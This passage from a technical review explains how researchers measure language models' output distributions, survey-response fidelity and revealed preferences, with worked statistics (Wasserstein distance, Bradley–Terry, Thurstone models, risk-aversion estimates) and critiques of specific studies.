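Results on new families improved, but 64% of the excess distance remained. Supervised training fitted familiar families better but greatly reduced general ability. For the biased coin, the probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is close to the target in absolute terms but still about eight times the target value.

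In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on opinion distributions and on draws from urns. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance on new prompts of these types, and 61% to 72% on an unfamiliar task about book preferences. When the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, training removed 56% to 69%. The model's knowledge score fell by 2.1 points.

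The paper's title suggests that the model could already state the distributions, but the main test of this asked it to identify each distribution's family and parameters, which the sampling prompts supply. When the model had to write out outcomes with their probabilities, the median distance from the target was 0.71, no better than for its samples. So the untrained model had trouble stating the probabilities as well as sampling from them. The training also changes the answer distribution, so it can help build a better simulator but can't be used to measure the original model.

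### Calibrating probabilities over meanings

An evaluator can also correct a model's probabilities afterwards, without changing the model. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, does this for questions such as how urgent a patient's case is. With one prompt, the model might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. With a reworded prompt, it might give them 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, so the total probability for that meaning is 0.60 with both prompts.

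A parser groups phrases in this way. Dixon adds a second step, which compares the grouped probabilities with a reference posterior, the correct probabilities of the possible states given the evidence. A correction to the log odds, fitted on some cases, then converts the model's probabilities into estimates for new cases. With two states, for example, the correction might halve the log odds, which would turn 90% (odds of 9 to 1) into 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

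Dixon tested this correction on simulated cases with three states and exactly known posteriors, using GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. For each model, he fitted the correction on 240 cases and tested it on 100 new ones. The average Jensen–Shannon error was 0.039 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.037 for GPT-4o mini. Before correction, the entropy of the model's probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the true posterior. Afterwards the correlation was 0.74, so the original probabilities contained useful information that their entropy did not reflect.

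The paper also reports that its 90% uncertainty regions contained the true posterior in 94% and 90% of the new cases. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because the method sets the size of the regions from errors on a separate set of cases. Even with a poor correction, it would reach about 90% coverage by making the regions larger.

Dixon compared phrase probabilities with percentages written out by the same model on 200 pieces of market commentary. The phrase probabilities matched the manually checked label in 88.5% of cases, compared with 81.5% for the written percentages, and had a better Brier score. The written percentages did better in the comparisons with human opinion surveys, so neither method is best for every target.

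The correction depends on the prompt. Ordinary paraphrases rarely moved the estimates beyond a margin set in advance, but putting the evidence before the definitions of the states did so in 29% of cases for one model and 19% for the other. Differences between repeated measurements made up less than 2% of the squared error, so more runs would have helped little. That figure is low partly because the settings minimised randomness. Fitting the correction also requires cases with known posteriors. These exist for simulated patients and bags of marbles, but not for questions about what a model itself prefers, because those questions have no outside frequency.

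## Survey studies: matching a population's mean and its distribution

Opinion surveys record how many people gave each answer to thousands of questions. Some researchers compare these figures with a language model's answers to find out whose views the answers resemble. Others hope to replace some human respondents with a model, because surveys are slow and expensive. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Horton with introducing the use of language models as subjects in economic experiments. Argyle and colleagues applied the idea on a larger scale the same year. They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election study and reported correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human data. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, by Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), suggests a more modest use, in which a model's predictions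 help researchers test a questionnaire before giving it to people.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) points out that these comparisons treat a simulated respondent as a random draw from the people who fit its description. If that were right, the model's answers would match the group's whole distribution as well as its mean.

### Scoring a match

Suppose people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 4, and three models each differ from them in a different way.

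| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Difference of means | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 2.2 | | | |
| Model X | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Model Y | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Model Z | 35% | 20% | 35% | 10% | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

Each model takes 30% of the answers away from option 2, so the total variation distance is always 0.30. But Model X moves them one step and Model Y moves them two. Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one step counts as 1. If $F_p(j)$ is the share of answers at $j$ or below, then on a scale with $k$ points

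$$W(p,q) = \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \bigl|F_p(j) - F_q(j)\bigr|.$$

For people, the shares at or below 1, 2 and 3 are 20%, 70% and 90%. For Model Y they are 20%, 40% and 60%, so the distance is 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Dividing by the length of the scale, here 3, gives a number between 0 and 1.

Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference of means, and the two are equal when all the probability moves in one direction. Matching Model Z's answers to the population's requires moving probability in both directions, so its mean can be exactly right even though its distribution is wrong. When the options have no order, as with political parties, counting the steps between them is meaningless. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) therefore uses total variation distance for unordered answers and Wasserstein distance for ordered ones.

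Suh and colleagues calculate two reference points for judging a model's distance from human answers. On a set of American poll questions, a uniform guess was 0.178 from the human answers on average, while a fresh sample of the same respondents was 0.031 away. A useful model's distance should be well below the first figure but can't be expected to fall below the second.

### Buying instant noodles

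In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a survey that 52 young adults in South Korea had taken in 2010. The respondents imagined a weekly shopping trip under each of 12 promotions, four for each of three brands of instant noodles, and said whether they would buy any noodles, which brand and how many packs. Nobody had published the data, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each prompt described one respondent. Each model answered five times for every respondent and promotion, which gave 3,120 responses to each version of the prompt.

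The researchers also made three baseline predictions from the human data. The pooled baseline predicts the overall human distribution for every promotion. The point baseline predicts that everyone buys exactly the mean number of packs for that promotion. The uniform baseline treats all quantities as equally likely. The table shows average errors for the number of packs.

| Prediction | Error in the mean | Wasserstein distance |
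|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2.63 | 2.98 |
| Pooled baseline | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Point baseline | 0.00 | 2.67 |
| Uniform baseline | 4.48 | 4.62 |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the most accurate means of the ten models, with about half of Gemini's error, so an evaluator who looked only at means would choose it, even though Gemini's distributions were closer to the human ones. The point baseline had perfect means, but its distributions were worse than those of eight of the ten models.

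No model came close to the pooled baseline, which ignores the promotions. Moon and colleagues conclude that models can match human means well and still get the distribution wrong. However, the pooled baseline also beat every model on the means, so by that standard none matched them well. That standard is demanding, because the promotions changed people's answers only modestly and the baseline includes the answers it is used to predict.

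The paper attributes the poor distributions to a loss of spread. This explanation fits Qwen3-VL-8B, whose error in the mean is less than half of its Wasserstein distance. It fits Gemini less well, because the two figures are almost equal, as they would be if its answers had mostly shifted in one direction. The table should be read with some caution, because it gives Llama-3.2-11B a Wasserstein distance of 1.67 and an error in the mean of 2.10, which is impossible if both figures cover the same answers.

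Models did much better at matching people's choice of brand. Five of the ten beat the pooled baseline, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.014 from the human shares, against 0.074 for the baseline. The prompts made this task easier by stating how each respondent divided their preference among the three brands. Four models answered yes every time when asked whether to buy at all. People said yes about 95% of the time, so these models were about five points off, but their unvarying answers could not show which promotions made a purchase more likely.

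Moon and colleagues also found that reasoning made the match worse. Averaged over all tasks, the divergence was 0.264 without reasoning, 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with structured reasoning. They suggest that reasoning commits a model to one justification and so narrows its answers. This is plausible, but a larger divergence does not by itself show a narrower distribution. The reasoning was also unusual because the model wrote background assumptions about a respondent before seeing any promotion, and the researchers pasted this text into all 12 prompts. Presenting the respondent's details as a structured list instead of prose had a larger effect, reducing the divergence from 0.283 to 0.237.

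### Census questions and the letter A

A model can also appear to match a population because of the way people answer, rather than because it has learned anything about them. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, to 43 models. They measured the probabilities the models gave to the option letters, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and are all old now.

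Every model substantially favoured or avoided the letter A, whatever answer it labelled. The researchers suspected that small models choose A because English sentences often begin with "A". When they relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, the small models preferred "I". Using less common letters such as R, S and N as labels somewhat reduced the preference for particular labels but increased the preference for particular positions.

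To correct for these habits, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The averaged answers of base models, which have had no training as assistants, were almost uniform on every question. People's answers vary far more from question to question. They split almost evenly on sex, for example, while most say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. A model that always picked A would also produce near-uniform averages, so these results do not prove that the base models were indifferent between the options.

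Models trained to follow instructions gave less uniform answers, but these were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4's answers were the closest to the human data, yet they were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only six of the 25 questions.

This creates a problem for studies that ask which group a model represents. Suppose a model's averaged answer is 50% yes and 50% no on every question. Its total variation distance is 0.05 from a group that splits 55 to 45 and 0.30 from a group that splits 80 to 20. The model seems to represent the first group better, although its answers contain no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Those groups'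 answers were the closest to uniform within their categories.

Newer models more often have the opposite fault, and their answers vary too little. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked people and models how likely various conclusions were, and people's ratings varied more than Gemini-3's on every item. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), instruction-tuned models varied less than people over 200 samples per question. The letter probabilities in *Speak vs. Know* were also too concentrated. A model with concentrated answers should look most similar to groups with a large majority for its most probable answer, so its similarity scores still depend heavily on how evenly each group is split.

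Order effects also persist. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale in half of its samples, which changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *GYROval* (2026), reordering the options is the only remedy when an evaluator sees just the model's written answers.

### One answer per question or many

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested how much the method of collecting answers affects the result. He asked four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey. The models either gave a score immediately or justified it first, and he used either greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, or sampling at temperature 0.7. The table shows the mean squared difference between the models' average answers and those of Americans, with every scale rescaled to run from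 0 to 1.

| Model | Score only, greedy | Score only, sampled | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

The same comparison gives 0.009 for the United States and Britain, and 0.069 for Germany and Iran, the most different pair of countries. With reasoning, Mistral's sampled answers therefore resemble those of another Western country, but its answers under greedy decoding don't resemble any country's.

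Sampling gave a closer match in all eight comparisons. One reason is that a greedy answer is a single point on the scale, while a country's score is an average. Suppose 60% of a country answers 1 and 40% answers 4. The country's mean is 2.2, but a model with exactly the same answer distribution would answer 1 every time under greedy decoding. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares whole distributions and also favoured sampling in seven of the eight cases. (The paper's text describes the opposite pattern, but its table is clear.)

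Reasoning brought the sampled answers closer to the population's for three of the four models, unlike in the noodle study. In this study, the models justified the particular answer they were about to give, so the two studies used "reasoning" to mean different things. Libovický found that the mean squared difference took about 100 samples to stabilize and the divergence took several hundred. Many of the earlier studies he reviewed had used only one to ten samples.

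Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined whether a model's similarity to a culture is stable enough to measure. They asked five leading models 180 questions with answers from 15 countries. Reversing the options, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number, often changed the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. This comparison understates the problem, because the paper's formula weights each format's mean by its share of the samples, which gives half the actual difference when the shares are equal.

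Khan and colleagues then told the models to answer as people from a particular country. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries were from each other. Prompts optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model instructed to imitate it. The ratios probably exaggerate the difference, because the models answered at temperature 0 and so did not show their averages. Temperature does not explain the instability under changes of format, because both formats used the same temperature. Khan and colleagues do not regard such evaluations as "fundamentally invalid", and recommend that researchers fix their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results.

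### Training a model to match

These failures mostly concern prompting, and training works better. Suh and colleagues trained four open models on 3,229 poll questions. For each question and each of 22 groups, such as Republicans or college graduates, training moved the model's probabilities for the answer letters towards the group's answers. They then tested the models on questions from other polls.

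| Average Wasserstein distance | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt without training | 0.173 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| After training | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

Without training, Llama-2-7B was hardly better than a uniform guess, which had a distance of 0.178. Training reduced the distance by 32% to 40% across the four models, but it was still about three times the 0.031 between samples of people. The models also improved on a survey by a different organisation and on groups missing from the training data, such as people over 65.

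A model could improve on all these tests by learning how Americans in general answer polls, without learning anything about particular groups. To check this, the researchers named one education group in the prompt and compared the model's predictions with another group's answers. The trained model's predictions were further from the second group's answers when the two groups' real answers differed more. The untrained model did not show this pattern, so training had taught the model to use the group description.

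Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested how well such training generalizes. Training a model with only one billion parameters on American opinion questions reduced the average Wasserstein distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Training on a single topic improved answers on almost every other topic. For instance, training on questions about COVID or politics clearly improved answers about trust in institutions.

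Jo explains this by the links between topics, but the model may simply have learned to spread its answers more evenly, which would help even on unrelated topics. Choosing one better temperature for all questions already reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of the total gain. But changing the temperature can't fix a model that ranks the options in the wrong order.

The training also made the model less accurate on a general knowledge test that uses the same option letters. A second version, trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on that test but often stopped its jokes before the punchline. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), a related study of many countries, found that models predicted responses less accurately for new questions than for new countries. This limits the models' usefulness,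 because researchers most need predictions for questions that nobody has asked yet.

### What a good match leaves open

A close match on new questions is evidence that a model can forecast how a group will answer in that format, but not that it holds the group's opinions, since a good forecaster can predict views it does not share.

A model can match a population's answer distribution perfectly on every question without matching how people's answers to different questions go together. For example, if half of a population supports a higher minimum wage and half supports stricter gun laws, anywhere from none to half of the population could support both.

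Evaluators usually ask each question in a separate conversation, which cannot reproduce such links. If the prompt is the same each time, the answers are independent draws, and any correlation between them is due to chance. Using different personas adds some correlation, because a persona can affect several answers, but answers drawn for the same persona remain independent. Among real people who fit the same description, answers to different questions are still correlated.

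Libovický avoided this by asking all the questions in one conversation and treating each conversation as a respondent. He then compared the correlations between answers with those in the human data. On his measure, two countries differed by 0.64 to 0.95, while the models differed from Americans by 1.17 to 2.13. When Mistral matched the human averages most closely, the difference was 1.62, and its answers were more strongly correlated than people's. The models may have been too consistent partly because they could see their earlier answers.

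Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had models fill in whole questionnaires, and trained a classifier to distinguish these from real census responses. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model. With equal numbers of model and census responses, the best possible accuracy is $(1 + \text{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance between their distributions. An accuracy of 90% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.8 (the paper gives 0.9).

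More recent work has not solved the problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a finding by Williams and colleagues that neither personas nor training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. It also cites a study in which a Gaussian copula did as well as the best language models. A Gaussian copula is a statistical method that generates artificial respondents from each question's distribution and the correlations between questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses this method as a baseline because a model that cannot beat it adds nothing to the patterns already in the human data. But a copula needs human answers to the same questions, so it cannot be used for questions that have never been in a survey.

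## Choice experiments: fitting a preference scale to a model's choices

Evaluators have to infer a model's own preferences from its choices, because there is no record of them like the human answers that survey researchers can check a model against. They ask the model to choose between two options many times, then look for a score for each option that would explain the results.

### From A-or-B answers to scores

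Suppose a model can write a poem, solve a puzzle or fill in a spreadsheet. An evaluator offers it each pair of tasks 20 times and asks for the answer "A" or "B". Each task in a pair comes first in half the runs, so a tendency to pick the first option favours neither task, though it may not show in the pooled counts.

The Bradley–Terry model, which is the Luce rule for pairs, gives each task $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that

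$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Only differences between scores matter, so the evaluator can set one score to zero. The odds of task $i$ beating task $j$ are $e^{s_i-s_j}$, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the poem beats the puzzle 12 to 8 and the puzzle beats the spreadsheet 15 to 5, the poem should beat the spreadsheet with odds of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time. In this example it wins 16 of 20, or 80%.

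No set of scores reproduces all three results exactly, so the evaluator chooses the scores that make the observed counts most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, these scores maximise the log-likelihood

$$\ell = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log P(i \text{ beats } j).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\, P(i \text{ beats } j),$$

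where $n_{ij}$ is the number of runs for the pair. At the best fit, each task's total wins therefore equal the total that the scores predict. The poem won 28 times, the puzzle 23 and the spreadsheet 9. With the spreadsheet at zero, the scores that match these totals are about 1.06 for the puzzle and 1.43 for the poem.

| Pair | Observed | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
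| Poem beats puzzle | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| Puzzle beats spreadsheet | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| Poem beats spreadsheet | 80% | 81% | 81% |

The last column comes from an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that each option's utility varies from one choice to the next and follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the draws for two options are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, and

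$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. With equal variances, this model usually gives almost the same probabilities as Bradley–Terry.

Letting each option have its own variance makes the model much more flexible. With $n$ options, it has $n$ means and $n$ variances, but the position of the means and the overall scale are arbitrary, which leaves $2n-2$ free parameters. Three options have four free parameters but only three pair frequencies, so a good fit is little evidence for the model. Five is the smallest number of options with more pairs (ten) than free parameters (eight).

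### Why an average win rate is not a preference

A simpler summary reports how often each option wins on average, without fitting a preference scale. Suppose a language model prefers A to B to C in 60% of its runs and B to C to A in the other 40%.

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

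The model chooses A over each rival 60% of the time, but B has the higher average because the model always chooses B over C. The average measures an option's average position in the ordering, and is a rescaled version of the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. But someone who reads the averages as preferences will conclude that the model favours B over A, when it chooses A over B 60% of the time.

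The result also depends on which other options the evaluator includes. Without C, A leads by 60% to 40%. If the evaluator keeps C and adds an option D immediately after A in both orderings, they become ADBC and BCAD. A always beats D, while B beats D only 40% of the time. The averages are then 73% for A and 60% for B, so A leads again, although the choices between A and B have not changed.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't solve this problem. When every pair has the same number of runs, the fitted scores always rank the options by total wins. For A, B and C, the best fit ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although A actually beats B 60% of the time. A Thurstone model with separate variances can match the same choices almost perfectly, but it gives A the highest mean. It does this by letting A's utility vary widely while those of B and C stay close together. Means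 of 2.5, 0 and −0.1 with standard deviations of 10, 0.02 and 0.02, for example, give win rates of 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and nearly 100% for B over C.

Bradley–Terry scores are still better than raw averages when options face different rivals. An option that meets only strong competitors will have a low win rate, and the fit accounts for their strength. Anyone reading a ranking of tasks in a developer's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, should therefore check which rivals each task faced, how the choices were combined, and what the results were for individual pairs.

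### Five hundred states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known large-scale attempt to measure a model's preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the world, asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They also presented each pair in reverse order, which presumably gives 20 answers per pair.

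The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often and fitted a Thurstone model with separate variances. They then asked mostly about pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitting the model after each batch. Close comparisons are the most informative, but concentrating on them makes raw win rates misleading, because highly ranked outcomes are mostly compared with each other.

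The study covered 18 open models and five commercial ones. As models became more capable, the fitted utilities predicted more of their choices on pairs left out of the fit, and the estimated rate of circular preferences fell below 1% for the largest models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have coherent value systems that emerge with scale.

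The accuracy measure gives only limited support for this conclusion, because it reduces each pair to the outcome the model chose more often and ignores how often the model chose it. If a model has a 55% chance of choosing one outcome, a sample of 20 answers will have a majority for the other outcome in about 25% of cases and a tie in another 16%. Even perfect utilities would then often fail to predict the majority choice, though they would almost never fail if the chance were 95%. Larger models were also more decisive, so some of the rise in accuracy could come from less sampling noise rather than more coherent preferences.

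Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt changed the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question, changed the option labels and put the questions after long software logs. The utilities before and after these changes were highly correlated, which is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable. But the outcomes include both a gift of ten dollars and a devastating asteroid impact, and with such a wide range, correlations can stay high even if many close comparisons change.

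*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites several studies in which models' choices changed with the order of options, how the question was asked, the persona or the reasoning settings. These results are another reason for caution about stability.

### When a model always answers A

The prompt doesn't let the model say that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that on close pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as expressing indifference, which averaging over both orders turns into 50%. Their evidence is that averaging makes the utilities predict held-out choices better. But averaging would also improve predictions if the model had a preference that a position bias obscured, so the improvement doesn't establish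 why the model repeats a letter.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) later offered twelve models pairs of identical investment portfolios. For a given pair, GPT-4o chose the same label almost every time, while Llama 3.1 8B split its answers much more evenly. So a model with no reason to prefer either option may well repeat one label, as the indifference explanation predicts.

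The reverse inference is less safe because a position effect can pull the balanced average towards 50% even when the model has a clear preference, as in the earlier tea and coffee example. If the effect is strong enough, an evaluator with ten runs per order may see only "A" answers. Offering "no preference" as a third answer would be a more direct test, although whether the model chooses it might also depend on the wording.

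### Exchange rates between lives

The most striking results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. By the paper's estimate, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The calculation begins with outcomes that describe different quantities of a good, such as lives saved in one country, and fits a curve to their utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of quantities at which their utilities are equal. If both curves have the same slope $a$, one unit of the first good is worth $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$ units of the second. A small slope magnifies the exponent, so a model that responds weakly to quantity can have an extreme exchange rate without strongly preferring one good to the other.

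In an invented case, the slope is 0.25, the gap between the curves is 0.576, and the random part of each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. The exchange rate is then ten to one, but the model chooses one life in the favoured country over one life in the other only 72% of the time, and two lives over one in the same country only 57% of the time. Its answers are odd mainly because it hardly distinguishes two lives from one. An evaluator who reports an exchange rate should therefore also report the slope and the direct comparisons.

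Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences by training Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. They simulated the assembly with Llama 3.3 70B, using six invented citizens per question. After training, the smaller model's agreement with the majority on unseen questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open-ended questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

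### Risk attitude, scale and temperature

Buchanan and Foster studied a narrower preference with known quantities on the menu. Their prompts describe two portfolios by expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent, and the model picks one with a single token. They assume that the value of a portfolio is

$$V = \mu - \beta R, \qquad R = \sigma^2 + \mu^2,$$

where a positive $\beta$ means that the model avoids risk. They also assume that the raw score for each answer token rises with this value at a fixed rate $\kappa$. At temperature $\tau$, the software divides the raw scores by $\tau$, so the log odds of the first portfolio are

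$$\log\frac{P_1}{P_2} = \frac{\kappa}{\tau}\,\Delta\mu - \frac{\kappa\beta}{\tau}\,\Delta R,$$

where $\Delta$ marks the difference between the two portfolios. A regression on many menus gives the slopes $\gamma_1 = \kappa/\tau$ and $\gamma_2 = -\kappa\beta/\tau$. Their ratio gives the risk attitude,

$$\beta = -\frac{\gamma_2}{\gamma_1},$$

because $\kappa/\tau$ cancels. Nothing in the choices separates $\kappa$ from $\tau$, however. A model with raw scores twice as far apart, sampled at twice the temperature, would make exactly the same choices.

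For example, suppose a model chooses between a safe portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10% and a risky one with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%. The risky portfolio's return is 5 percentage points higher and its $R$ is 875 higher, so the model prefers it if $\beta$ is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. The rounded estimates for two OpenAI models fall on opposite sides of this threshold and imply the following choices.

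| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion β | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Scale at temperature 1 | 0.381 | 0.488 |
| Risky portfolio chosen, temperature 1 | 39% | 68% |
| Risky portfolio chosen, temperature 0.5 | 30% | 81% |

Lowering the temperature makes both models' choices look more decisive, but it doesn't change $\beta$ or the preferred portfolio. Similarly, halving the temperature doubles all Bradley–Terry scores without changing their order. Mazeika and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between average utilities at different temperatures. We should expect this for one-token answers, and a common change of scale doesn't affect correlations. If a model reasons before it answers, temperature also affects the reasoning, so the log odds may not scale with the inverse of the temperature.

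For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster read the raw scores directly. For the five commercial models, they sampled 20 answers to each of 800 prompts, which covered 400 pairs in both orders. All twelve models were risk averse under the assumed formula, with $\beta$ between 0.0031 and 0.0114. The scale varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B. Buchanan and Foster say they used a value that changes linearly with $\beta$ to avoid a problem that Apesteguia and Ballester described in 2018. With some other standard utility functions, the difference in value between two gambles shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows, so a near-even split could mean either moderate or extreme risk aversion.

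They then tested the method by training Llama 3.1 8B to have a known risk attitude. With a target of 0.0045, the estimate on new menus was 0.004560, and with a target of 0.0001 it was 0.000087. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but with the printed standard errors of 0.000017 and 0.000003, each target is about four standard errors from its estimate. The estimates are close enough for most purposes, but the intervals are too narrow.

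Scores fitted to choices between pairs may also fail to predict choices among more than two options. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the original two changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other, slightly for some models and greatly for others.

### Separating beliefs from utilities

Portfolio prompts state the risks, but in many decisions the model has to judge them itself. For example, a model choosing which insurance claim to investigate has to judge both how likely fraud is and how much it matters. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) examines what such choices can reveal. In his model, the log odds of choosing one option over another are $\alpha$ times the difference in their expected utilities, where $\alpha$ is the chooser's sensitivity. The worst consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. This fixes the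 utility scale; otherwise, doubling $\alpha$ and halving every utility would leave all choice probabilities unchanged.

Even with the utility scale fixed, beliefs and utilities are hard to separate because choices depend on their product. Suppose an option leads either to a middling consequence or to the worst one, which has a utility of 0. If the model assigns the middling consequence a probability of 0.8 and a utility of 0.5, the option's expected utility is 0.4. A probability of 0.5 and a utility of 0.8 give the same figure. Comparing many options rules out some combinations, but in Helzner's simulations the choices still gave only weak information about beliefs and utilities, although they allowed a precise estimate of $\alpha$.

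Adding gambles with stated probabilities, the obvious remedy, hardly helped in practice. When Helzner added them while holding the total number of choices fixed, the intervals for the utilities narrowed by less than 1%, and he detected no gain in precision for $\alpha$. With unlimited data, the gambles do identify the utilities, because beliefs don't enter the calculation when the probabilities are stated.

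Better-chosen gambles might help more, and Helzner leaves their design to future work. A gamble is most informative when the chooser is close to indifferent. If a consequence has utility 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 20, a model offered that consequence or a 90% chance of the best one will almost always take the gamble. That choice gives less than a hundredth as much information about the utility as a choice between the same consequence and a 50% chance of the best one. But an evaluator has to know the utility roughly before choosing the gamble.

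Helzner also applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at different sampling temperatures, testing each model on insurance claims and on bets on coloured balls in urns. The data supported an effect of temperature on sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task and were inconclusive in the other two.

### Repeated answers or many hotel rooms

An evaluator can collect many answers to one question or one answer to each of many questions. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*. They described 480 hotel rooms that differed in price and six features, grouped them into 240 pairs, and asked each model, at temperature 0, to book one room from each pair for a user.

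They then fitted a model of the same form as Bradley–Terry, except that a room's score is a weighted sum of its features and price. Willingness to pay is the price increase that exactly cancels the benefit of a feature. If the feature adds $b_k$ to the score and each extra dollar adds $b_{\text{price}}$, which is normally negative, then

$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{b_k}{b_{\text{price}}}.$$

(The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but its results include it.) The scale cancels here too. After standardising the features, the researchers estimated a coefficient for hotel club access of 9.94 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.94 with Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini's price coefficient exceeded Llama's in magnitude by an even larger factor, so its estimated willingness to pay for the club was less than half of Llama's. The table gives willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars, with estimates for hotel guests from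 a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Alcohol in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

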